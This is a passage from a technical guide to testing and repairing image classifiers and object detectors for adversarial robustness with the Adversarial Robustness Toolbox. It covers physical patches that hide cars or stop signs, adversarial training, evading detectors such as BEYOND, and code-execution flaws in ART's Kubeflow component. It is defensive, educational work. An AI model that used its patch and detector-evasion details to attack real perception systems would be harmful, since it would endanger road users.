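An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, so testers usually measure it with *mean average precision* (mAP) instead of plain accuracy. mAP combines how many real objects the detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct, averaged over classes. mAP alone isn't enough for the road-sign team, because a patch that hides one stop sign hardly changes it on a street full of correctly detected cars. Armory, a testing platform that runs ART's attacks, also reports the share of objects the detector misses, the share it misclassifies, and the number of false objects per image.

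The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) lists several suitable attacks, including Adversarial Patch, DPatch, RobustDPatch and Adversarial Texture. HEART's documentation describes GRAPHITE, which chooses the size and shape of a sticker and can work from the model's predicted labels alone. The `attack_losses` setting in ART's wrapper for PyTorch detectors adds four losses by default, covering the class, the position of the box and whether an object is present, according to *art.estimators.object_detection*. An attack that raises this total may move boxes or change labels without hiding anything. If the threat is a missed stop sign, the tester should choose the losses accordingly and count missed signs.

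The default transformations matter just as much. `AdversarialPatchPyTorch` varies the size and rotation of the patch but not its brightness. `RobustDPatch` can vary cropping, brightness and rotation, but all three are off by default. A patch made with those defaults may work on the training images but fail when filmed from another angle. A tester who then concludes that printed patches are harmless has underestimated the danger, because an attacker would optimise for those angles.

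### Digital patches compared with filmed ones

Woo and Lee made patches to hide cars from YOLOv3, an older detector that they had adapted to aerial images. They tried one patch on the roof, three strips around the car, and two strips beside it. Without a patch, the detector's mAP was 56.2%. The filmed results in the last column come from a side street seen from about 40 metres up, and give average objectness as a share of its level without a patch:

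| Placement | mAP, random patch | mAP, optimised patch | Digital cut in objectness | Objectness left when filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 20.0% | 6.0% | 72.6% | 20–34% |
| Around the car | 27.3% | 7.5% | 85.5% | 43–75% |
| Both sides | 39.7% | 10.9% | 67.4% | Not reported |

The strips around the car reduced objectness the most in the digital test, but the roof patch reduced it more when filmed. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint make the strips less effective, while a roof patch moves with the car. The reversal depends on the measure, because the roof patch already produced the lower mAP in the digital test. Results also varied widely between cars and lighting conditions. In a car park filmed by drone, the roof patch left between 21% and 75% of the objectness.

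A random patch on the roof accounts for 36 of the 50 points of mAP lost, so simply covering part of the car caused most of the fall. Woo and Lee instead attribute most of it to the optimised patterns. Their filmed results include no random patch, so they can't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the car. Woo and Lee also credit their table of filmed results to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so that part of the evidence may be older than the paper. A tester should always print a plain or random patch of the same size as the optimised one and film it under the same conditions.

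Filmed tests are often too small to show whether digital results hold in the physical world. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) reports a 12.1% success rate in simulation and an upper bound of 13.3% on the success rate in an indoor physical test with a model car. The true physical rate could match the simulated one or be close to zero.

A better design is to film the same patch under a planned set of conditions. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes a test of 30 printed patches at five light levels, distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, and angles from −90° to 90°, which produced 540 frames. The test showed that PAD, a defence that finds and removes patches, also removed people, a fault that digital tests had missed. For a road sign, the team should report results separately for each distance and angle, since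 a patch that works only at 3 metres may take effect too late to matter.

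## How do findings become fixes, and do the fixes hold?

A successful attack gives the team an input that the model gets wrong. Before changing the model, the team has to confirm the failure, judge how much it matters and find its cause. After the repair, the team has to attack the model again.

### From a failure to its cause

The tester should first run the altered input through a fresh copy of the complete system. If the system accepts ordinary image files, the tester should save the altered image as an 8-bit file, reload it and check whether the model still gets it wrong. Saving the file rounds the pixel values, and an attacker who can only upload files can't use a change that this rounding removes.

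The record of a failure should include:

- a hash of the model file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) and the versions of ART and the machine-learning library
- the estimator's settings, especially `clip_values` and `preprocessing`
- the attack and all its settings, including those left at their defaults
- the random seeds
- the original input, the altered input, the correct label and the model's output

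The seed lets someone repeat the search, although a GPU may add numbers in a different order and produce a slightly different result. The altered input is better evidence, because anyone can check it by running the model on it once.

Severity depends on the harm an error would cause and the effort the attack requires. A failure is urgent if a printed sticker makes the model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign and the attacker needs only the model's output labels. If the model merely confuses two parking signs and the attack requires its parameters, the fix can probably wait.

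To find the cause, the tester changes one thing at a time and repeats the attack:

| What the tester sees | Likely cause | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| The altered input exceeds the budget or the valid range | A fault in the test | Correct the test and rerun it |
| The failure disappears without the resizing or filtering step | That step | Replace the step |
| One class fails far more often than the rest | Too few varied training examples of that class | Collect more |
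| An attack on a table fails when `mask` freezes one column | Heavy reliance on that column | Verify or drop the column |
| Almost every input fails at a small budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low average loss on the worst permitted version of each training example. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as a minimisation around a maximisation:

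min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the model with parameters θ. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. Run projected gradient descent against the current model to find a high-loss version of each example.
3. Calculate the loss on these versions, using the original labels.
4. Update the parameters to reduce that loss.

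During adversarial training, the attack has to run again for every batch because each update changes the model, and examples that fooled it earlier may no longer do so. The model could also learn to recognise a fixed set of examples.

For a linear model, the inner maximisation can be solved exactly. The example model from earlier sections, s = 2a − 3b + c + 0.1, scores 0.9 on the input (0.6, 0.3, 0.5). An L-infinity budget of 0.1 lets an attacker lower that score by up to 0.6, which is the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adversarial training therefore calculates the loss from a score of 0.3. This favours weights that keep scores high while the sum of their absolute values stays small.

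Adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy, partly because it teaches the model to ignore faint but useful clues. Suppose a texture differs by 0.02, on average, between two kinds of road sign. Together with hundreds of similar clues, it helps the model classify ordinary photographs. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, can change the texture by more than that difference, so the model learns not to rely on it.

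The other drawback of adversarial training is computing time. Each attack step needs a forward pass to calculate the loss and a backward pass to find its gradient, so a ten-step attack adds roughly ten extra passes in each direction for every batch. Bartoldson's team puts the computation for such a training iteration at 9 times that of an ordinary one. This is a little below the 11 times that counting passes would suggest, probably because the attack steps don't need gradients for the model's parameters. At that rate, a ten-hour training run would take almost four days.

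### TRADES and ART's trainers

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, separates accuracy from consistency. Its loss is

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original input. The second penalises any change in the model's output under attack, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The number β sets the balance between the two terms.

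Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original input and 0.6 under attack. The first term of the TRADES loss, the cross-entropy on the original input, is 0.105. The second term is β times the divergence between the two outputs, which is 0.226. With β = 1, the total is 0.33, and the divergence term accounts for about 68% of it. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, the total is 1.24 and the share rises to about 91%. A team can train several models with different values of β and choose among them, but it must check each for gradient masking, which some TRADES settings cause.

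ART's basic class for adversarial training is `AdversarialTrainer`. Nicolae and colleagues describe its `ratio` setting, which is the share of each batch that the trainer replaces with adversarial examples. The default is 0.5, and a value of 1 trains on adversarial examples alone. If the tester supplies several attacks, the trainer switches between them from batch to batch. It can also use attacks aimed at a different model, in which case the examples have to transfer to the model being trained.

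Later versions of ART added classes for specific adversarial training methods. `AdversarialTrainerMadryPGD` follows the method of Mądry and colleagues, `AdversarialTrainerTRADESPyTorch` uses the TRADES loss, and `AdversarialTrainerFBFPyTorch` saves time by using a one-step attack from a random start. The Mądry class has a default ε of 8, which suits images on a 0-to-255 scale. On a 0-to-1 scale, that default would let the attack change any pixel to any value.

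This script repairs a copy of the model and leaves the original available for comparison:

```python
import copy
import numpy as np
import torch
from art.attacks.evasion import ProjectedGradientDescent
from art.defences.trainer import AdversarialTrainer
from art.estimators.classification import PyTorchClassifier

network = copy.deepcopy(model)
repaired = PyTorchClassifier(
    model=network,
    loss=torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss(),
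    optimizer=torch.optim.SGD(network.parameters(), lr=0.01, momentum=0.9),
    input_shape=(3, 32, 32),
    nb_classes=10,
    clip_values=(0.0, 1.0),
    preprocessing=(0.5, 0.25),
)
attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(
    estimator=repaired, norm=np.inf, eps=8 / 255,
    eps_step=2 / 255, max_iter=10, num_random_init=1,
)
trainer = AdversarialTrainer(repaired, attacks=attack, ratio=1.0)
trainer.fit(x_train, y_train, batch_size=128, nb_epochs=50)
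```

### The best results and their cost

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models by the lowest robust accuracy that any accepted evaluation has found. The ImageNet figures below come from *RobustBench*, the guide to the benchmark's software by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. The L-infinity budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
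|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson, the most robust | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |
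| ImageNet | MIMIR Swin-L, the most robust | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The Mądry and TRADES models use the same network design. The TRADES model has 9 points higher robust accuracy and 2 points lower clean accuracy, although its evaluation used a very slightly smaller perturbation budget and other training choices may also have differed. MixedNUTS combines a robust network with an ordinary one, which improves clean accuracy but gives up some robustness and requires running both networks for each prediction.

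Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images by 12.5 percentage points. The most robust ImageNet model, Swin-L, is more accurate on clean images than the ordinary ResNet-50, but it is a much larger and newer design, so comparing the two ResNet-50 models is fairer.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, made this kind of comparison for 184 robust models. Where the same design had no published accuracy after ordinary training, Bunzel used a similar one. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points:

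| Dataset and norm | All comparisons | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 8.5 | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but sorted into 100 classes. The loss in accuracy is roughly twice as large, so a team with many similar classes shouldn't expect a loss as small as CIFAR-10's. The figures for ordinary models come from published papers and model collections that used different training methods, so a team should train its own ordinary model for comparison.

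Researchers disagree about whether the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. Bunzel cites Tsipras and colleagues, whose theoretical analysis treats it as inherent, and Pang and colleagues, who argue that a better definition of robustness can reconcile robustness with accuracy. The loss has shrunk in Bunzel's figures, but they don't settle the dispute. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, but newer network designs account for some of that gain. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the table of the benchmark's records may miss more recent progress.

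A repair can also cause failures that don't show up in clean or robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model got 74.4% right, while three models built to resist L-infinity attacks got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image damage, but a road-sign team should test the repaired model in fog, rain and darkness, which are far more common than attacks.

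### How far more computing can go

The most robust CIFAR-10 model trained on 300 million synthetic images, while the original training set has only 50,000. To find out what even larger models and datasets would achieve, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on datasets of different sizes and image quality. One of the formulas they fitted to the results has the form

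loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. (This β is unrelated to the one in TRADES.) The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, but E remains. Better synthetic images reduce both B and E.

The fitted curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The record model used a little over 10²¹, about a billionth as many. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain. Bartoldson's team expects better training methods and network designs to help more than scaling up alone.

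People may not do much better than 90% either. In a small study, the same team showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the record model, and estimated that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. In one, a horse no longer looked like a horse to the participants. Fort's demonstration with a lecture audience, described earlier, is consistent with this. If the estimate is right, the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 is about 16 points rather than 26, and a pass mark of 95% at this budget would require a model to give answers that people wouldn't.

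### Filtering the input

Retraining is slow, so a filter in front of the existing model looks attractive. *Feature squeezing* reduces the number of values an input can take. For inputs between 0 and 1 and a depth of b bits, Nicolae and colleagues give the formula

x ← ⌊x · (2ᵇ − 1)⌋ / (2ᵇ − 1)

where ⌊…⌋ means rounding down. With b = 3, each feature has eight possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7. The filter turns both 0.50 and 0.53 into 3/7, which removes the difference. But it turns 0.57 into 3/7 and 0.58 into 4/7, so a change of 0.01 becomes one of 0.14. If values are spread evenly, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can push about 44% of them across a threshold.

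In the linear model, the 3-bit filter makes the input (0.6, 0.3, 0.5) easier to attack. Without the filter, an attack needs a budget just above 0.15. With it, a budget of 0.13 is enough. The attacker submits (0.47, 0.43, 0.37), the filter changes this to (3/7, 3/7, 2/7), and the score falls to −0.04. An attack that uses the rounding's exact gradient would not find this altered input, because that gradient is zero.

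*Spatial smoothing* replaces each pixel's value with the median of the values around it. In a 3-by-3 window, one white pixel among eight dark ones disappears. An attacker must change at least five of the nine pixels to move the median much, so smoothing helps against L0 attacks, which change only a few pixels. An L-infinity attacker can raise all nine by ε, which raises the median by ε too.

JPEG compression discards fine detail within small blocks of an image, and that detail often includes much of an attack's pattern. But in tests by Pintor and colleagues, compression gave almost no protection against attacks designed to account for it.

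ART includes several other filters. Thermometer encoding turns each value into a row of zeros and ones, which blocks ordinary gradients just as rounding does. Total variance minimisation keeps a random set of pixels and rebuilds a simple image from them, so an attacker must average over the random choices. PixelDefend uses a neural network to move an image closer to normal training images. Purification with diffusion models uses a similar idea, and it failed once researchers calculated the gradients correctly.

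RobustBench generally excludes defences that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation for each input. Croce and colleagues explain that such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. A filter may still stop careless attackers who copy examples from the internet.

### Detecting attacked inputs

A detector rejects suspicious inputs without changing the classifier. ART's early detectors include two that are themselves classifiers, trained to tell clean examples from adversarial ones. One examines the model's inputs, and the other examines the values in one of the model's internal layers. Both need adversarial examples for training, and a detector trained on one attack may miss another.

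*Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measured this weakness in LNG, another detector that learns from adversarial examples. The measure was the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. Against AutoAttack, LNG's AUC was 84.0% when it had been trained on the attacks in the test and 58.5% when it had been trained only on the Carlini and Wagner attack.

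He's team proposed BEYOND, the detector that ART added in version 1.19.0, which needs no adversarial examples. It works as follows:

1. Make 50 altered copies of the input, for example by rotating it or shifting its colours.
2. Run the copies through a second network that has learned, without labels, to treat altered copies of a picture as alike.
3. Count how many copies get the same label that the main classifier gave the input.
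4. Count how many copies have an internal representation similar to the input's.
5. Reject the input if either count is too low.

A clean picture usually resembles its altered copies, while an adversarial change may stop working when the picture rotates. The developers set the thresholds so that BEYOND rejected 5% of clean images. It then caught the following shares of attacks that ignored the detector, at a budget of 8/255:

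| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 86.2% | 61.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 82.8% | 89.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| AutoAttack | 93.4% | 84.3% |

He and colleagues then used Orthogonal-PGD, an attack designed to fool the classifier without triggering the detector. An attack counted as a failure if the detector caught it. BEYOND kept robust accuracy at 88.4% with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5 colour steps), but only 13.8% with a budget of 8/255 (8 colour steps). Four other detectors fell to 0% at the larger budget, but an attacker who knows about BEYOND still usually succeeds at that budget.

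Combining BEYOND with an adversarially trained classifier raised the result at 8/255 to 94.5%. That figure needs checking, because in a separate test four such combinations had robust accuracies of only 81% to 84% against AutoAttack, which didn't try to avoid the detector. An attack that takes the detector into account should be at least as effective as one that ignores it, so either the two tests measured different things or the 94.5% comes from a weak attack.

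BEYOND's developers say it resists attack because fooling its label check takes a large change to the input, while fooling its similarity check takes a small one, so the two gradients often cancel out. Cancelled gradients hinder gradient-based attacks, but they don't prove that no input can pass both checks. All these tests come from BEYOND's developers, so a team considering it should write its own attacks, including one that uses no gradients.

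False alarms matter as well. Suppose a system processes 20,000 images a day, 10 of them attacks, and its detector catches 9 of the attacks with a 5% false-alarm rate. The detector also rejects about 1,000 harmless images, so staff who review the rejections will find one attack in every 112 images.

### Repairs outside the model

Some failures are easier to fix by changing the model's inputs. If a loan model relies heavily on an income figure that applicants type in, the lender can take the figure from payslips instead. If no trustworthy source exists, the team can drop the column and retrain. It should then repeat the attack, because the new model may rely on another column that applicants can change just as easily.

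Limiting queries slows black-box attacks. The HopSkipJump script in an earlier section used about 6,200 queries per image for its direction estimates alone. With a limit of 200 queries a day, one account would need about a month to make that many. The limit does little against an attacker with many accounts, and almost nothing against one who prepares the image on a substitute model and submits it once.

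A second source of information helps if the same attack can't fool both. Two networks that read the same camera image may make the same mistake, but a sticker on a sign can't change a map of known sign locations. Suppose attacked signs fool the camera system 37% of the time and the map lacks 5% of signs. If these failures are independent, both sources fail on about 2% of attacked signs. The team then has to decide what the vehicle does when the camera and the map disagree.

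Human review suits decisions that can wait, such as large loans. Reviewers need to see the original evidence as well as the model's answer, and there need to be enough of them to handle the expected number of alarms. A team can also narrow the model's use. A sign reader that isn't safe enough to control the brakes may still be useful for updating maps, where a mistake does less harm and someone can correct it.

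### Retesting the repaired model

A retest needs both the saved adversarial examples and new attacks on the repaired model. The linear model shows why the saved ones aren't enough. An attack with a budget of 0.2 produced the input (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), which scores −0.3. Suppose a developer repairs the model by adding the unit from the section on gradients:

s = 2a − 3b + c + 0.1 + 10 · max(0, b − 0.45)

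The new model classifies the saved example correctly, with a score of 0.2. But projected gradient descent, run on the new model with the same budget, finds (0.40, 0.42, 0.30), which the model misclassifies with a score of −0.06. The fix moved the weakness to a nearby input, and testing only the saved example would have missed it.

Three entries in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking show the same problem at full scale. Each is a modification of a model that was already robust. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, and the stable neural ODE adds a block designed to damp disturbances. The figures are robust accuracies:

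| Repair | Original model | Repaired, AutoAttack | Repaired, further attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on Bartoldson's model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack, all three repairs appear to help, but further attacks lowered each repaired model's score to below the original's. The original models didn't face the same extra attacks, so the table doesn't prove that the repairs did harm, but there is no remaining evidence that they helped. The choice of attacks also affects rankings. Bunzel uses only AutoAttack and therefore ranks a MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench ranks it second.

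To expose the weakness in MeanSparse, evaluators had to adapt Auto-PGD to the repair by using an approximate gradient for the new component. For the neural ODE, they added adversarial examples made for the unrepaired model. Those examples fooled the repaired model on images where AutoAttack had failed, so old examples are worth keeping even after a repair seems to make them obsolete.

In the script below, `x_old` contains the first attack's output for every image in `x_test`:

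```python
def correct(x):
    return repaired.predict(x).argmax(axis=1) == y_test

clean = correct(x_test)
old = correct(x_old)
new = correct(attack.generate(x=x_test, y=y_test))

print("Clean accuracy: ", clean.mean())
print("Robust accuracy:", (clean & old & new).mean())
print("Fooled only by old examples:", (clean & new & ~old).sum())
```

If the last number is large, the new attack is missing weaknesses and probably needs fixing. The script runs only one attack. A full retest should add Auto-PGD with two loss functions, a black-box attack and an attack designed to target the repair.

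The team should also hold back some images for the retest, because developers who choose among repairs using one test set will tend to pick a model that happens to do well on it. Repeated testing also makes a lucky pass more likely. If a model's true robust accuracy is exactly at the pass mark and each test uses new images, the lower end of the 95% range will exceed the mark about 2.5% of the time. Over five rounds, the chance of at least one such pass is about 12%.

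### A release decision

The figures in this example are invented. A team wants its road-sign classifier to control a car's automatic braking. Before testing, the team sets three pass marks and requires the lower end of each 95% range to exceed its mark. Both tests use an L-infinity budget of 8/255, but on different sets of 2,000 images, each including 400 stop signs.

| Measure | Pass mark | First test | After the repair |
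|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 94% (93–95%) | 92% (91–93%) |
| Robust accuracy, all signs | 60% | 41% (39–43%) | 63% (61–65%) |
| Robust accuracy, stop signs | 70% | 38% (33–43%) | 71% (67–75%) |

The first model fails, and the team saves all 1,060 adversarial examples that the attacks produced. Almost every class fails at small budgets, so the team chooses adversarial training.

The repaired model gets 1,007 of the 1,060 saved examples right, or 95%. Its robust accuracy on the new images is 68% under projected gradient descent. Adding the other attacks and examples made for the old model lowers this to the 63% in the table. These are good results for a repair, though RobustBench lists CIFAR-10 models with similar figures.

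The repair costs 2 points of clean accuracy. If the cars read 100,000 signs a day, that means 2,000 more mistakes a day with no attacker involved. Under attack, accuracy rises by 22 points. If q is the share of signs that someone has attacked, the repair reduces the total number of mistakes only when

22q > 2(1 − q)

which requires q to be above 8%. No plausible attacker alters one road sign in twelve. But the team judges that a mistake an attacker chose would do 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, since an attacker would pick the most dangerous sign. The 22 then becomes 2,200, and the repair is worthwhile if attackers alter more than about one sign in 1,100. The answer depends almost entirely on two guesses, so the team records both with the decision.

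The repaired model passes on clean accuracy and on signs overall. It scores 71% on stop signs, but fails there because the low end of the range, 67%, is below the mark. The team could test more stop signs, but if the true figure is 71%, they would need about 7,900 to reduce the margin of error to one point. Lowering the mark to 65% after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of setting it.

Under its own rules, the team can't release the model for braking, but holding it back entirely would give up uses in which a missed stop sign endangers nobody. The team therefore restricts the model to map updates, and a person checks every report that a stop sign has disappeared. For braking, the team plans to add the map comparison and test the camera, classifier and map together on new images, with a new pass mark for the combined system.

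## Is the toolbox maintained and safe to run, and what do other tools cover?

A team that retests its model after every repair may depend on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) for years. In that time, PyTorch and other machine-learning libraries will change, and researchers will publish stronger attacks. If nobody updates ART, it may stop running on new models or miss weaknesses that newer attacks would find.

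### How long robustness tools last

Owotogbe and colleagues studied 28 open-source robustness tools, 11 of which came from an earlier comparison. To find the rest, they drew 43 search terms from the documentation and code of those 11 and searched GitHub for Python projects, which produced 334 more candidates. They checked each by hand and kept 17, rejecting the others, which included tutorials, loose scripts and code that only reproduces one paper.

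A tool counted as active if its main code had at least one commit (a saved change) in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five tools met this standard: ART, SecML-Torch, SecML-Malware, ASTRA-RL and LLMart. Another 22 were inactive, and the owner of the remaining tool, PromptBench, had archived it, making it read-only.

The median time from a tool's first commit to inactivity was about 3.4 years, by an estimate that accounts for the five tools still active. Elsewhere the paper gives 2.9 years. The figures differ by almost exactly 180 days, so probably the shorter one is the age at the last commit and the longer one includes the waiting period.

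ART's first commit dates from 2017. Its 109 contributors have made 13,057 commits, about four times as many as the next busiest project, CleverHans. But its recent record is weaker. Of the pull requests (proposed code changes) opened in 2021, 296 had been closed by January 2026, compared with 60 of those opened in 2024. ART's issues took an average of 173 days to close, while the other four active tools each averaged less than 52 days. This comparison is a little unfair to ART, because it had closed 903 issues, while ASTRA-RL had closed only one.

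ART's newest release, 1.20.1, came out 18 days before the study's 180-day window opened, so the project counted as active because of later commits. The released package doesn't include those commits. According to releasealert.dev, ART has had 67 releases, about five weeks apart on average, but none followed 1.20.1 in the eleven months to June 2026. OpenTrain's page on ART, last checked on 9 June 2026, dates the latest repository change to 12 December 2025. Without a newer commit, ART would have become inactive under the study's rule at about the time of that check.

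The Linux Foundation's LFX Insights rates ART's health as "Fair", with 43 points out of 65. ART lost most of the other points for its pace of development. Three active maintainers can approve changes, and the median response takes 30 days. If one or two of them moved to other work, a fix could take a long time. People still use the library, and pepy.tech counted 27,716 downloads in 30 days, including automated builds.

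Commit counts don't show whether a library works. AutoAttack's last commit was in 2023, but a benchmark that kept changing would be less useful for comparing models. A project can also get frequent documentation commits while an attack stays broken. Owotogbe and colleagues give the same caution and use "inactive" only to mean "no recent commits."

A tester can check in an hour or two whether ART works with the model's version of PyTorch by installing them together and repeating an example with a known result, such as the official ART notebook described earlier. If the example works, the team can save the environment as a container image, a package that holds the software and everything it depends on. The same test will then still run if a later PyTorch release breaks ART.

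### Three security flaws in the Kubeflow component

Kubeflow is a platform for running machine-learning jobs automatically on a cluster of computers. ART includes a component that runs a robustness test as a step in a Kubeflow pipeline, so that every new model is tested against attacks before release. On 12 May 2026 the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published three flaws in this component that affect versions up to 1.20.1. Each lets an attacker run their own code on the machine running the test.

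In CVE-2026-31229, the component opens model files with PyTorch's `torch.load` function but doesn't set `weights_only=True`. Without that restriction, PyTorch uses pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can call any Python function, so a malicious file can run code as it loads. An attacker could put such a file in the storage that the pipeline reads, or change the `model_id` setting to point to one. PyTorch 2.6 and later turn the restriction on by default, which may protect pipelines that use those versions.

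The other two flaws come from using Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail* (2026), the component passes the names of the loss function and the optimiser to `eval`. NVD's *CVE-2026-31230 Detail* (2026) describes the same mistake with `--clip_values` and `--input_shape` in the script for the fast gradient sign method. `eval` turns an entry such as `(0, 1)` into a pair of numbers as intended, but it also runs an expression that copies the machine's passwords to another server if someone enters one.

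All three flaws have a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The score is based on an attacker being able to reach the component over a network without logging in, but in practice the attacker has to control a pipeline's settings or its model storage. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-31230* (2026) recorded no known exploitation as of 13 May and put the chance of exploitation below 1%. The danger is greatest where many people can submit models or edit pipelines. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31230* confirms that the copy of ART in its OpenShift AI platform is vulnerable, rates the flaw "Important" and advises customers to let only trusted users create or change pipelines.

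No fix had appeared by early July 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31230 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026) still listed that flaw as new, with no fixed version, on 5 July. Its records for the other two, *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026) and *CVE-2026-31228 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026), showed the same status on 8 July and 22 June. A team that uses the component should look for a release after 1.20.1 whose notes mention these CVE numbers. Until it finds one, it should remove the component or restrict access to it.

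Developers may not get an automatic warning about CVE-2026-31230. Its entry in the GitHub Advisory Database, *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) thru 1.20.1* (2026), doesn't link the flaw to a software package, so Dependabot, GitHub's service for warning developers about vulnerable dependencies, raises no alert for it.

The core library is probably unaffected by these particular flaws. NVD places all three in the Kubeflow component, and a tester who writes scripts like the ones in earlier sections never runs it. But nobody has published an audit that clears the rest of ART, and the tester's own script can easily contain the same mistakes. This version avoids them:

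```python
import ast
import torch

weights = torch.load("model.pt", map_location="cpu", weights_only=True)
model.load_state_dict(weights)

clip_values = ast.literal_eval(clip_text)

losses = {"cross_entropy": torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss}
loss = losses[loss_name]()
```

Here `model` is a network the team built from its own code, and the file supplies only its parameters. `literal_eval` accepts plain values such as numbers and tuples but does not call functions. The dictionary limits the loss to names the team has approved.

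### Why untrusted models need isolation

Safe loading isn't always possible. A supplier may deliver a model with its own Python code, or in a file that opens only with the loading restriction turned off. Testing such a model means running untrusted code.

Suppose the road-sign team wants to compare its classifier with one downloaded from the internet. The test machine probably holds the team's unreleased model, its private test images and a password for shared storage. Code hidden in the downloaded file could copy all three. Because that code runs in the same process as the attack, it could also interfere with the test and make the model look more robust than it is.

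The team should therefore run the test in a container or virtual machine that holds only the model, the test images and the attack library. vuln.today's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox CVE-2026-31228* (2026), an AI-generated analysis, suggests using an account without administrator rights, a read-only file system and no outbound network access. These are sensible precautions for any untrusted model. A black-box test needs a network connection, but the team can limit it to the address of the service under test. A virtual machine gives better protection than a container because a container shares the core of the host computer's operating system.

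Kubeflow's own access controls shouldn't be the only barrier. Ada Logics' *Kubeflow security audit* (2026) reports code that was supposed to authenticate but didn't, and a model downloader with a path-traversal flaw, which can let a file name point outside the intended folder.

### How ART compares with other attack libraries

The counts in this table come from Owotogbe and colleagues:

| Tool | Models it suits | Attacks | Defences | Last commit | Active in January 2026? |
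|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Neural networks, tree ensembles and other conventional models; images, tables, audio, video | 74 | 37 | 2025 | Yes |
| Counterfit | Image, table and text models | 82 | 0 | 2025 | No |
| Foolbox | Neural networks in PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, mainly for images | 55 | 0 | 2024 | No |
| Torchattacks | PyTorch image classifiers | 34 | 0 | 2023 | No |
| CleverHans | Neural networks in PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX | 18 | 1 | 2023 | No |
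| TextAttack | Text classifiers and other language-processing models | 16 | 0 | 2025 | No |
| SecML-Torch | PyTorch classifiers | 5 | 0 | 2025 | Yes |
| AutoAttack | Image classifiers, mainly in PyTorch | 4 | 0 | 2023 | No |

Counterfit and TextAttack had commits in 2025, but not in the last 180 days before the count.

The number of attacks in a library is a poor guide to the quality of a test, partly because the same attack differs in strength between libraries. The totals also overlap because some libraries can run others' attacks. Counterfit, a Microsoft project, is mostly a common interface to other libraries' attacks, including ART's, so using it alongside ART adds fewer new attacks than its total. SecML-Torch can call Foolbox's attacks. ART's 74 attacks include evasion attacks and attacks on training data and privacy.

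ART is the obvious choice for a team that wants to attack and defend a model with the same library, or that works with decision trees. None of the other seven tools has more than one defence, although a team can do adversarial training with any of them by calling an attack inside its own training loop. For a PyTorch image classifier, ART and the original AutoAttack code make a good pair.

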